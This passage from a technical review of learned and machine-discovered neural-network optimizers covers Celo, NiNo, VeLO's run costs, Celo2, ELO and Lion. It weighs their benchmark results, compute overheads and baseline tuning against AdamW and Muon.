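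| Per-weight network from *Practical tradeoffs* | 24 GPU-hours | 1.05 | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| Smaller VeLO, retrained | 24 GPU-hours | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Released VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | 1.41 | 0.00 | – |

Celo also beat 15 hand-designed optimizers, including NAdamW with the best of 1,000 settings per task. It outperformed a version of VeLO retrained on Celo's small compute budget, and the paper's claim that Celo outperforms VeLO is true only of that version. The released VeLO was clearly better than Celo, though the test tasks were much more similar to VeLO's meta-training tasks than to Celo's. Celo came surprisingly close with less than a hundred-thousandth of the chip time.

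In tests that removed parts of Celo, the learned rule without a schedule scored 0.99, about the same as Adam. Adam's formula with a learned schedule scored 1.06, and the two learned parts together scored 1.20. Training both parts at once instead of in two stages lowered the score to 0.89. Giving the LSTM gradient statistics for each tensor, as VeLO's design does, made no real difference.

Longer meta-training runs helped too. With meta-training runs of up to 5,000 steps and test runs of 10,000, Celo scored 1.85 and the smaller VeLO scored 0.34. But the full Celo was unstable on the larger AlgoPerf workloads, and Moudgil and colleagues later dropped the learned schedule because it did not generalize to large tasks.

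### NiNo's occasional predictions

NiNo acts far less often than μLO or Celo and is simpler to meta-train. Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, let Adam train a model for 1,000 steps and saved the weights every 200. A second network, NiNo, then predicted from the last five copies what the weights would be many steps later:

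$$\hat w_{t+k} = w_t + f_k(w_t,\, w_{t-200},\, w_{t-400},\, w_{t-600},\, w_{t-800})$$

The program replaces the current weights with the prediction, and Adam continues from there for another 1,000 steps.

Training NiNo is an ordinary prediction problem. Knyazev and colleagues trained 1,000 small models with Adam and saved about 1.6 million checkpoints. They then trained NiNo to minimize the difference between its predicted weight changes and the actual ones. Because the checkpoints supplied the correct answers, the team didn't need nested training loops, evolution strategies or estimates of how one step affects a loss thousands of steps later.

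Earlier systems of this kind, called weight nowcasters, predicted each weight from its own past. NiNo treats the model as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as the connections between them, so a prediction can draw on neighboring weights. The graph also reflects that neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, if their connections move with them. In a transformer, neurons can swap places within an attention head but not between heads. A simpler graph that ignored this restriction saved much less training on language models.

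On nine small tasks, four of which had supplied NiNo's training data, NiNo reduced the number of steps needed to match Adam by an average of 48.9%. One language model reached the target in 7,000 steps instead of 13,500. But fitting a straight line to each weight's recent values and extending it saved 28% without a learned model, so more than half of the benefit came from simple extrapolation.

Adam's learning rate was also tuned but held constant, and a decaying one might have produced some of the same saving. NiNo predicted parameters further ahead early in a run than near the end. Without this adjustment, the average saving fell to 40.8%. The adjustment requires setting the run's length in advance, as VeLO does.

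The saving was less consistent on larger models. It was about 40% for a language model with 7 million parameters, 15% for one with 29 million, and about 30% for a 111-million-parameter model in the style of Llama 3. The largest model was no deeper or wider than the 29-million-parameter one. About 98 million of its parameters were in its input and output tables, because Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the model's width was 384. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about networks with many more layers or wider ones.

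Running NiNo once every 1,000 steps added less than 0.5% to training time on the 7-million-parameter model. Each prediction needed about as much memory as a training step with a batch size of 16 to 32. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) adapts the idea to predict a model's future performance instead of its weights, and uses the predictions to choose which training runs to continue.

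### What learned optimizers cost to run

μLO, Celo and VeLO all apply a small network to every weight at every step. For Celo, this network has 30 inputs, two hidden layers of four units and two outputs. Each connection needs one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic per weight is

$$2\times(30\times4+4\times4+4\times2)=288\ \text{operations}$$

The forward and backward passes take about six operations per weight for each input in the batch. With $B$ inputs, the optimizer's arithmetic as a fraction of theirs is

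$$\frac{288}{6B}=\frac{48}{B}$$

For a language model, $B$ is the number of tokens. At 4,096 tokens the fraction is 1.2%, and at 524,288 it is about 0.01%. By this count, a learned optimizer should add almost no overhead at scale.

Measured times are much longer. Janson and colleagues trained a 355-million-parameter language model on an A100 GPU with 4,096 tokens per batch. The forward and backward passes took 590 milliseconds. Adam's update took 20 milliseconds, and a straightforward PyTorch version of VeLO took 2,379 milliseconds, about four times as long as the passes.

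Most of the difference comes from moving data. An A100 can perform roughly 40 ordinary arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from its main memory. The forward pass uses each fetched weight for many tokens, while an optimizer fetches several numbers for each weight and uses them only for that weight. VeLO's 288 operations take about as long as moving seven numbers, but writing 30 inputs to memory and reading them back once moves 60. The straightforward code repeated such transfers many times because it ran a separate small GPU program for almost every operation.

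PyLO reduces the traffic by going through the weights twice:

1. It computes the 30 inputs for each weight in the chip's fastest memory and keeps only their average squares, which it needs to put the inputs on a common scale.
2. It computes the inputs again, rescales them, runs the small network and changes the weight, without ever writing the inputs to main memory.

PyLO cut VeLO's update time by 88%, to 284 milliseconds, even though it calculates every input twice. This is strong evidence that arithmetic was not the bottleneck. μLO's network, with 32 units in each hidden layer, needs about 16 times as much arithmetic per weight as VeLO's, yet its update took only 12% longer. The comparison isn't exact, because VeLO also has to run its LSTMs. The code could probably be faster, since at full memory speed PyLO's two passes over VeLO's data would take only about 12 milliseconds.

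Not storing these inputs also saves memory. For a model with a billion parameters, 30 inputs per weight at four bytes each would take up 120 gigabytes. The original version of VeLO, written for Google's JAX software, ran out of memory at this size on an 80-gigabyte GPU, while PyLO's version fit. VeLO still stores three momentum averages and an average squared gradient for each weight, which take up 16 gigabytes, compared with 8 for Adam.

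The table lists the costs. The last column is for a 125-million-parameter language model on four H100 GPUs, each of which updated a quarter of the weights.

| Optimizer | Averages stored per weight | Update alone, 355M model (ms) | Whole step, 355M model (ms) | Whole step, 125M model on four GPUs (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2 | 20 | 610 | 96 |
| Muon | 1 | – | – | 98 |
| μLO | 4 | 319 | 909 | 105 |
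| VeLO | 4 | 284 | 874 | 109 |
| Celo2 (rough estimate) | 4 | – | – | 111 |

The Celo2 estimate assumes that Celo2 stores the same averages as VeLO. The estimated step time is VeLO's plus the extra time Muon takes over Adam, because Celo2 applies both a small network and Muon's orthogonalization. Celo2 lacks VeLO's LSTM, so its actual step time could be lower.

With 4,096 tokens per batch, VeLO's whole training step took 43% longer than Adam's. Janson and colleagues used 524,288 tokens per update in their full training run. If a single A100 processed these in 128 smaller batches, the forward and backward passes would take about 75 seconds, and using VeLO instead of Adam would make the step only 0.35% longer. If 128 GPUs shared the batch instead and each repeated the whole optimizer update, the overhead would return to 43%. Large training runs use many chips to process such batches quickly,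 so a large batch alone doesn't remove the overhead.

Dividing the update among the chips removes most of this overhead. On four GPUs, it reduced VeLO's overhead relative to Adam from 28% to 13%, and μLO's from 37% to 9%. With more chips, each would compute less of the update, but they would still have to exchange the updated weights.

Small models benefit least. On 14 of the 15 test tasks for which *Celo* reports both step times, a step with Celo took more than twice as long as one with Adam. Celo's typical 1.86-fold reduction in steps would therefore not have saved time on most of these tasks. For a small vision transformer with a batch size of 128, the formula gives an overhead of at most 38%, but a step took 39.5 milliseconds with Celo and 6.7 with Adam.

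PyLO also made it easier to test VeLO against a well-tuned baseline. On the 355-million-parameter language model, trained on 10 billion tokens, VeLO ended with a loss of 2.89, compared with 2.91 for tuned Adam with a cosine schedule and 3.18 for μLO. On the vision transformer, VeLO reached about 78.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for Adam. Both models were within the range of sizes where VeLO had worked before, and the gain on the language model is so small that taking 13% more time per step could cancel it.

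## Celo2 and ELO at 1.3 billion parameters

The best evidence that meta-training with little compute can produce an optimizer for large models comes from two 2026 papers. Moudgil and colleagues presented Celo2 at the ICLR conference and used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, well beyond the size at which VeLO began to fail. In July, Huang and colleagues published ELO, a way of meta-training such optimizers on longer runs. Eugene Belilovsky co-wrote both papers. Both optimizers rely much more on hand-designed parts than VeLO did, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from learning.

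### How Celo2 computes a step

Celo2 keeps the small per-weight network from Celo and drops the learned schedule, which had not worked on large tasks. For a weight matrix $W$, each step goes as follows:

1. Celo2 updates its running averages: momentum over three timescales, the squared gradient of each weight, and the mean squared gradient of each row and column.
2. It builds 28 inputs for each weight from these averages, the gradient and the weight itself. These are the inputs of the 197-parameter rule without its eleven functions of the step number. Celo2 divides each input by its typical size across the matrix.
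3. A network with two hidden layers of eight units turns the 28 inputs into one number per weight. Together these numbers form a matrix $D$.
4. The Newton-Schulz iteration orthogonalizes $D$, as Muon does with momentum.
5. Celo2 rescales the result $O$ so that its entries have a root mean square of 1, multiplies it by the user's learning rate $\eta$, and applies ordinary weight decay.

The last part, in symbols, is

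$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{O_t}{\lVert O_t\rVert_{\text{rms}}} - \eta\lambda W_t$$

AdamW trains the embedding table and one-dimensional parameters such as biases. Celo2 doesn't use the loss or the planned length of the run, so it shouldn't have the same trouble that VeLO has with continuing a finished run. The user chooses the learning rate and a schedule, as with AdamW.

Because of the rescaling, the network can't affect the size of a step. Ignoring orthogonalization, suppose it returns 0.02, −0.01, 0.04 and 0.02 for four weights. The root mean square is 0.025, so the rescaled values are 0.8, −0.4, 1.6 and 0.8. They would be the same if every output were a hundred times larger. On unfamiliar inputs, the network can still produce a bad direction, but not a huge step. Earlier learned optimizers used the raw output, so they lacked this protection.

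The learned part is tiny. A network of this shape has 313 parameters, and the released weights file for *celo2-base*, a variant without orthogonalization, is 1.83 kilobytes.

### From 8-by-8 images to language models

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. As with Celo, the meta-loss was the average loss over a run of 100 to 2,000 steps. PES estimated the gradient for the optimizer's parameters every 50 steps. Meta-training took 100,000 updates and 4.5 hours on one GPU.

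They then trained three language models. The step counts in the table follow from the published batch sizes.

| Language model | Tokens per parameter | Approximate steps | Best learning rate, Celo2 | Learning rate, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 20 | 4,600 | 0.000464 | 0.0198 |
| 124 million | 20 | 4,700 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |
| 1.3 billion | 10 | 12,400 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

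Training stayed stable at all three sizes, and Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO. Moudgil and colleagues describe the largest model as a million times larger than the meta-training tasks, but by parameter count it was roughly 200,000 to 540,000 times as large. A classifier with 32 hidden units for 8-by-8 images has about 2,400 parameters if the images are gray and 6,500 if they are in color. Even at the smaller ratio, nobody had shown a learned optimizer working so far from its meta-training tasks.

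Celo2's lead over AdamW is weaker evidence than its stability. AdamW's learning rate on the largest model, 0.0002, comes from OpenAI's published recipe for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues had shown how much faster an optimizer can be than that recipe when only the learning rate is changed. The AdamW runs also used $\beta_2 = 0.999$, although Moudgil and colleagues call 0.95 the standard choice for language models and use it in Celo2. When they raised Celo2's equivalent setting to 0.999, the loss of the 30-million-parameter model rose by 0.08. AdamW might not be as sensitive, but some of Celo2's lead could come from this setting.

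The 1.3-billion-parameter result also seems to rest on a single run per setting, which is normal for models of this size, but a method that is stable in one run can diverge in another. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports a method that trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model successfully from two random starts but diverged on a third.

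In the longest run, Moudgil and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times as many as in the longest meta-training run. Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps and also beat AdamW. But they tried seven learning rates for Celo2, while VeLO needed only one run, so Celo2 took more compute in total. All the optimizers began to overfit at about 66% accuracy, so the run is limited evidence about the quality of the resulting models.

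Celo2 also did about as well as tuned AdamW on three Atari games with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method on which VeLO had failed. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, but the result suggests that not all learned update rules share VeLO's problem. Celo2 doesn't use the loss as an input and lets the user set the schedule, so it has fewer ways to fail when the task keeps changing.

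### The near tie with Muon

Muon is a harder test than AdamW, because Muon and Celo2 share almost everything except the matrix they orthogonalize. Muon orthogonalizes momentum and Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of its network. On the 124-million-parameter language model, Moudgil and colleagues got these final validation losses:

| Optimizer | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2, matrix steps multiplied by 0.2 | 3.35588 |
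| Muon, matrix steps multiplied by 0.2 | 3.35636 |
| Celo2, default | 3.36785 |

The gap between the first two is 0.00048, so the Celo2-trained model gave the correct token a probability about 0.05% higher, in relative terms, than the Muon-trained model did. Two runs with the same optimizer usually differ by more than that. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 between runs of a 50-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds. If the noise was similar here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.0027 \approx 0.0038$, about eight times the gap. The Celo2 figure is also the better result from two variants.

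So the result can't show that Celo2 beats Muon, but it does suggest that the two are probably within about 0.01 of each other. That would still be impressive for a rule meta-trained on small images, since Muon led AdamW by 0.04 in the earlier 760-million-parameter comparison. Some benchmarks have rules to keep small gaps from being mistaken for real differences. One track of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model, lets entrants change only the optimizer and its settings, and any improvement must exceed statistical noise, according to the company Prime Intellect.

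The multiplier of 0.2, which Kimi's version of Muon uses to match the size of AdamW's steps, mattered far more than the learned rule. Adding it to Celo2 lowered the loss by 0.012, about 25 times the gap between Celo2 and Muon.

The best learning rate was 0.01 for Muon and 0.000464 for Celo2. This gap is unexpected, because both optimizers rescale their matrix steps to the same size, and it complicates the comparison. Either Celo2's learned directions suit much smaller steps, or the two programs differ in some other way. Weight decay is multiplied by the learning rate, so the matrices also decayed about 20 times as fast under Muon.

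### Which choices mattered

Moudgil and colleagues tested their design choices on Celo2-base, which uses the small network to train every parameter and omits orthogonalization. They meta-trained variants of it and used each to train the 30-million-parameter language model with a tuned learning rate.

| Change to Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.812 |
| No random rescaling of weights during meta-training | 4.417 |
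| Four hidden units per layer | 4.128 |
| Sixteen hidden units per layer | 3.857 |
| Thirty-two hidden units per layer | 3.869 |
| No rescaling of the output | 3.961 |
| Output rescaled only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Network also outputs a magnitude for each weight | 3.900 |
| Magnitude averaged over each tensor | 4.075 |

Randomly rescaling the weights, the task augmentation that VeLO and Celo had used, made by far the largest difference. Optimizers meta-trained with it could use a higher learning rate, which sped up training.

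Rescaling the output helped only when it was part of meta-training. Adding it afterwards gave a slightly worse result than not rescaling at all. This is presumably because a network meta-trained without rescaling learns to express the right step size in its output, and rescaling removes that information, while a network meta-trained with rescaling learns to use its output only for the pattern of the step. Gentler versions of rescaling did less well. Dividing by an accumulated size of past steps gave a loss of 3.860, and capping only the large steps gave 3.999 or 4.084, depending on how the team set the cap.

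The magnitude output came from the 197-parameter rule. Once the program rescales every step, this output can change only the relative sizes of the steps within a tensor. Removing it improved transfer, and so did using eight hidden units instead of 16 or 32. A plausible explanation is that the extra output and hidden units let the optimizer fit the four small image tasks too closely. But meta-training the same design repeatedly would also give slightly different optimizers, so the small differences in the table may not be reliable.

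The 313 parameters were learned from images alone, but the team chose the shape of the network and the settings around it by looking at results on a language model. The 30-million-parameter language model was therefore not an entirely unfamiliar test.

On the 124-million-parameter model, Celo2-base was stable with the schedule and weight decay as its only hand-designed parts. Orthogonalization improved it, and so did using AdamW for the one-dimensional parameters. Both changes helped even when added after meta-training, and they helped more when meta-training included them. Orthogonalization slows each step, and a Celo2 step took about 1.3 times as long as an Adam step.

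### Why random restarts waste meta-training

Celo2's meta-training never went past step 2,000, and most of it covered much earlier steps. The program drew the length $N$ of each run from a log-uniform distribution between 100 and 2,000, so the probability that a run goes beyond step $n$ is

$$P(N>n)=\frac{\ln(2000/n)}{\ln 20}$$

Every run covers the first 100 steps, but only 23% of runs reach step 1,000 and fewer than 2% reach step 1,900. The average run has 634 steps. By this calculation, the first 100 steps receive about 16% of all meta-training compute, as much as the last 1,000 steps combined.

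Huang and colleagues consider this wasteful because the optimizer learns to handle the early steps first. Making runs longer would not solve the problem, because errors would build up and make the gradient estimates noisier.

ELO instead starts most runs from a state saved in the middle of an earlier one. The program watches the loss $\ell_n$ and keeps a difficulty score:

$$V_n=\max\left(0,\; V_{n-1}+\ell_n-\ell_{n-1}\right),\qquad V_0=0$$

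This equals the current loss minus its lowest value so far. Suppose the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.2 by step 800, climbs to 1.7 by step 1,100 and then falls to 1.5. The score stays at zero until step 800, peaks at 0.5 at step 1,100 and then drops to 0.3. The program finds the step with the highest score and saves the state from 50 steps earlier, here step 1,050, so that the next run passes through the peak. Huang and colleagues intended the score to catch stalled progress as well as divergence, but the score doesn't change while the loss stays flat.

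The next run starts from the saved state with 80% probability and from random weights otherwise. The resume buffer holds only one state, since older ones would reflect an outdated version of the optimizer. It also stores the accumulated noise that PES needs, so resuming adds no bias to the gradient estimate. Because a resumed run can itself be saved and resumed, meta-training reaches steps up to 17 times as far into a run as the standard method does.

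### Learning from an expert, then without one

The buffer alone made meta-training unstable. Early in meta-training the optimizer is still poor, and the buffer soon exposes it to very long runs. Its errors compound, the loss grows exponentially, and the gradient estimate becomes mostly noise.

Huang and colleagues therefore let a hand-designed optimizer, the expert, do most of the work at first. Let $\Delta^{E}_n$ be the expert's step and $\Delta^{L}_n$ the learned optimizer's. The network in training moves by a mixture of the two:

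$$w_{n+1} = w_n + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta^{E}_n + \alpha\,\Delta^{L}_n$$

Over the 100,000 updates of meta-training, $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. At the start the expert alone determines how the run goes, so the loss reveals nothing about the learned optimizer. An imitation score fills the gap:

$$L_{\text{imit}} = 0.7\left(1-\cos(\Delta^{E}_n,\Delta^{L}_n)\right) + 0.3\,\Big|\,\lVert\Delta^{E}_n\rVert-\lVert\Delta^{L}_n\rVert\,\Big|$$

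$$L_{\text{meta}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{imit}} + \alpha\,\ell_n$$

The first term of the imitation score compares directions and the second compares lengths. If the expert's step is (0.3, 0.4) and the learned one is (0.4, 0.3), the lengths are equal, the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 0.028. If the learned step is (0.6, 0.8), it has the right direction but is twice as long as the expert's, and the score is 0.15. Scoring direction and length separately worked better than using the squared difference between the steps, and direction needed the larger weight. The imitation term vanishes by the end of meta-training, so the learned optimizer can outperform the expert.

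ELO's two parts, imitation and the buffer, depend on each other. With imitation alone, the optimizer transferred well to language models but improved little on long runs. The best expert to imitate was Adam for a small per-weight network from *Practical tradeoffs* (a version with two layers of 32 units) and Muon for Celo2, which has the orthogonalization needed to copy Muon. Meta-training Celo2 with ELO took 6 hours and 25 minutes on an H100 GPU, 24% longer than without ELO.

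### How ELO compared with AdamW and Muon

Huang and colleagues used the same four 8-by-8 image tasks as Celo2, then trained two full-sized networks on ImageNet for 50,000 steps with batches of 2,048 images. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation for each method.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 accuracy | Vision transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.9% | 74.2% |
| Small per-weight network | 65.4% | 31.8% |
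| Small per-weight network with ELO | 73.9% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.3% | 76.3% |

The table includes a rerun of the original Celo2 against AdamW, though by a closely connected team. Celo2 beat AdamW by 0.8 percentage points on the vision transformer, consistent with its earlier win on a vision transformer, but lost by 1.8 points on ResNet-50. With ELO, Celo2 beat AdamW on both. The ResNet-50 result is not strong evidence, because AdamW is a weak baseline for that network and none of these runs reached MLCommons' target of about 77.4%. The learned optimizers also needed stronger data augmentation than AdamW to avoid overfitting, as one might expect from VeLO's results on the same network.

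On language models, ELO-Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters, though its margin over Muon at 124 million was small. In another comparison, on a 350-million-parameter model trained on 7 billion tokens, it clearly beat AdamW and matched Muon. At 1.3 billion parameters, with about 10 billion tokens and 19,000 steps, Muon won. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones do.

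The way ELO's settings were chosen may explain part of this pattern. The expert, the weight decay and the probability of resuming were picked by comparing results on the 124-million-parameter language model, which makes ELO's narrow win over Muon there less convincing. The 1.3-billion-parameter model differed most from the model used for tuning. Tuning on the language model was hard to avoid, because an earlier test that needed less compute was a poor guide. In that test, on a small network for 32-by-32 images, a resume probability of 10% gave the lowest loss, while the language model did better with 80%.

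Celo2's best learning rate fell by a factor of 23 between 30 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Celo2 normalizes its steps but doesn't include μP or a fitted rule for scaling the learning rate, so someone training a larger model would have little idea where to start.

### How much is still learned

VeLO's developers wanted to learn the whole optimizer. Celo2 gives most of the job back to people:

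| Part of the optimizer | VeLO | Celo2-base | Celo2 | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a matrix's step | Learned | Learned | Learned, then orthogonalized | Momentum, then orthogonalized |
| Size of the step | Learned | Set by the user | Set by the user | Set by the user |
| Schedule | Learned | Set by the user | Set by the user | Set by the user |
| Weight decay | None, or an optional penalty | Set by the user | Set by the user | Set by the user |
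| Embeddings and biases | Learned | Learned | AdamW | AdamW |

Even for the weight matrices, orthogonalization removes part of what the network produces. Celo2's network determines the directions of the step, and the Newton-Schulz iteration then makes the step about equally strong in all of them. A square matrix with $n$ rows has $n^2$ degrees of freedom, but an orthogonal one has $n(n-1)/2$, about half as many. For a matrix four times as wide as it is tall, about seven eighths of the degrees of freedom remain.

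AdamW also updates a large share of the weights in small models. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the embedding table holds about 65% of the parameters in the 30-million-parameter model, 31% in the 124-million model and 8% in the 1.3-billion model. The learned rule therefore has the most influence in the largest model, where ELO-Celo2 lost to Muon.

People also designed the network's inputs, which include momentum (which Muon orthogonalizes) and momentum divided by the square root of the average squared gradient (essentially Adam's step). A network that output one of these inputs unchanged would reproduce a good hand-designed update direction. Meta-training adds a way to combine 28 such quantities.

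The comparison with Muon at 124 million parameters comes closest to measuring the value of that combination, since Muon uses plain momentum in its place. It showed no benefit beyond the noise. This agrees with an earlier result for Celo, whose learned rule scored about the same as Adam when used without its learned schedule. It is also what we would expect if most of Celo2's advantage over AdamW came from orthogonalization.

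But ELO provides evidence that the learned parameters do matter. It kept Celo2's architecture, orthogonalization and normalization and changed only how the network's parameters were found. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 2.3 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 1.4 on the vision transformer. The gain was larger for the small per-weight network, which has no orthogonalization and handles biases and embeddings itself. ELO raised its accuracy on the vision transformer from 32% to 75%, one point above AdamW. With ELO, the small network also slightly outperformed AdamW on the 124-million-parameter language model. It is therefore the better example of a mostly learned update rule that can compete with AdamW, although the user still supplies a cosine schedule and a tuned learning rate.

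It is less clear how far these optimizers have moved beyond their teachers. On the language model, the network that imitated Adam ended slightly ahead of AdamW, and the one that imitated Muon ended slightly ahead of Muon. Meta-training may have made only small improvements to rules that people had already found. A direct test would be to meta-train ELO-Celo2 with a weaker teacher and check whether it still matched Muon.

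### Later work

As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of Celo2 or ELO, or a run with either on a model above 1.3 billion parameters. The newest design, presented in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026), is much smaller in scale. Its meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours, and unlike Celo2, it also learns the step size.

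The optimizer divides the weights into groups of at most 256. For each group, it stores recent gradients individually and merges older ones into averages over separate, longer stretches of time. A network with about 37,000 parameters gives each stored gradient or average a nonnegative coefficient, and the step is their weighted sum. This is in effect a form of momentum in which the network recalculates the weighting of past gradients at every step. The optimizer was meta-trained on runs of 160 steps but still worked over 100,000 steps.

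Choi and colleagues compared the learned optimizer with Adam and SGD at default settings, so the results apply only to someone who does no tuning. On BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, the learned optimizer reached a validation loss of 3.46, against 3.81 for Adam. In both runs, however, Adam trained the embedding and output tables, which hold about nine tenths of the weights in a standard BERT-Tiny. The advantage on this model disappeared when the learned optimizer had a history of only 63 steps. On GPT-Tiny, the learned optimizer reached 4.250 and Adam 4.268, but each step of the learned optimizer took 2.3 times as long, so Adam would probably have reached a lower loss if run for the same amount of time.

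## Optimizers found by machine search and written as formulas

Every learned optimizer described so far keeps at least part of its update rule in the weights of a neural network. Researchers have also used programs to search for better rules written as short formulas or code, which people can read, edit and paste into existing training code. As this report has used the terms, such a rule is neither hand-designed, because a program found it, nor learned, because it contains no neural network.

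### Writing a formula symbol by symbol

Bello, Zoph and colleagues at Google tried this in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They built formulas from a basic pattern:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\; b\big(u_1(a_1),\, u_2(a_2)\big)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are quantities such as the gradient, its sign, or a running average of the gradient or its square. Each $u$ is a function of one number, such as a square root or an exponential, and $b$ combines their results, for example by addition or division. Adam's basic step uses the running average of the gradient for $a_1$, the running average of the squared gradient for $a_2$, a square root for $u_2$, and division for $b$.

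A recurrent network called the controller wrote each formula one symbol at a time. The researchers then used the formula to train a small image network for five passes through CIFAR-10, and the network's validation accuracy served as the controller's reward. After the search, they kept the best formulas and no longer needed the controller.

Two of the results were PowerSign and AddSign, which in their simplest forms replace the gradient $g$ with

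$$g\, e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g\,\big(1+\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)\big)$$

where $m$ is the running average of the gradient. If $g$ is 0.05 and agrees in sign with $m$, PowerSign uses 0.136 and AddSign uses 0.10. If they disagree, PowerSign uses 0.018 and AddSign uses zero. Bello and colleagues reported gains of up to 0.4 percentage points on ImageNet with a small image classifier, but neither formula came into common use.

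### The search for Lion

Six years later another Google team, Chen, Liang and colleagues, searched a much larger space in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Their candidates were whole programs of any length, which could combine 45 mathematical functions and create new variables. Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. The team tested two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

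The search therefore started from AdamW and used evolution. It kept a population of programs and repeatedly copied a good one, changed the copy by inserting, deleting or altering a line, and scored the result by training a small model with it. Before training, it checked each program for errors and for equivalence to one already scored. A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained models with only about a tenth of them.

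Each search ran on 100 TPU v2 chips for about three days, and all the searches together took about 3,000 chip-days. That is roughly 100 TPU-months, or one-fortieth of the chip time used to meta-train VeLO, which ran on newer and faster chips.

In a long search, programs could keep improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones, just as the 197-parameter rule in *Practical tradeoffs* had improved on one classifier and deteriorated on another. The team therefore tried promising programs on tasks ten times as large as those in the search, and only programs that beat the baseline went on to tasks a hundred times as large. Finally, they produced Lion by removing lines that had little effect and simplifying what was left by hand.

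### Lion's formula

Lion keeps a single running average, $m$, and uses only the sign of the step it computes:

$$u_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(u_t) + \lambda w_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

The default values are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, so the newest gradient counts for 10% of the current step but only 1% of the stored average. This lets Lion react to a sudden change while the average still reflects the longer trend. Suppose $m$ is 0.020 and a large gradient of −0.25 arrives. Then $u = 0.018 - 0.025 = -0.007$, so Lion raises the weight. The stored average becomes $0.0198 - 0.0025 = 0.0173$, which is still positive, so an ordinary gradient at the next step will probably lower the weight again.

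Lion moves every weight by exactly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, apart from weight decay. AdamW's steps are usually smaller than its learning rate, so Chen and colleagues advised dividing AdamW's learning rate by 3 to 10 when switching to Lion and multiplying the weight decay by a similar factor.

The formula is simple enough to prove things about. Suppose a weight starts within $1/\lambda$ of zero. After one step,

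$$|w_t| \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,\frac{1}{\lambda} + \eta = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

so it can never leave that range, however long the run. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the limit is about 1.67. Another team, led by Lizhang Chen, went further in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023) and showed that Lion minimizes the loss subject to this limit. For VeLO, whose weights may have grown without control on long runs, nobody could read off such a guarantee.

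### Lion against a tuned AdamW

Lion's developers reported that vision transformers trained on a Google collection of photographs needed as little as a fifth of the pretraining compute they needed with AdamW. For language models, they claimed only similar or better results.

Wen and colleagues included Lion in their 2025 comparison of carefully tuned optimizers for language models. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW, so comparing them with the same settings is unfair to at least one of them. Once tuned, Lion trained about as fast as AdamW but slower than matrix methods such as Muon.

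*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers on language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and found that none was best on every measure. Rankings changed with model size, text length and type of task. Matrix methods transferred most reliably, though their steps took substantially longer.

Lion still saves memory, since it stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. It also proved stable at scale when MosaicML used it in 2023 to train MPT-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. No learned optimizer has a comparable success on record.

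*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) used an evolutionary search over weighted combinations of simple operations to find an optimizer that outperformed Adam on image tasks. Like earlier searches, it arrived at sign-based updates, and it dropped Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. Three searches with different methods have thus produced sign-based updates, although all three had the sign function among their building blocks.

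### Optimizers written by language models

Since 2025, many groups have had a language model propose optimizers, run the tests and revise its ideas. Unlike evolutionary search, which changes programs at random, a language model can draw on the published literature and give a reason for each change. The size of the reported gains depends heavily on the baseline.

In *CliffSearch* (2026), Anthropic's Claude evolved update rules for a small model that predicts characters in Shakespeare. Over 10,000 steps, the best rule reached a loss of 1.77, against 2.44 for the version of Adam that the search started from. That Adam was evidently poorly tuned, since the public nanoGPT code, from which the model came, reaches about 1.47 on the same text with AdamW, though possibly with a different model size.

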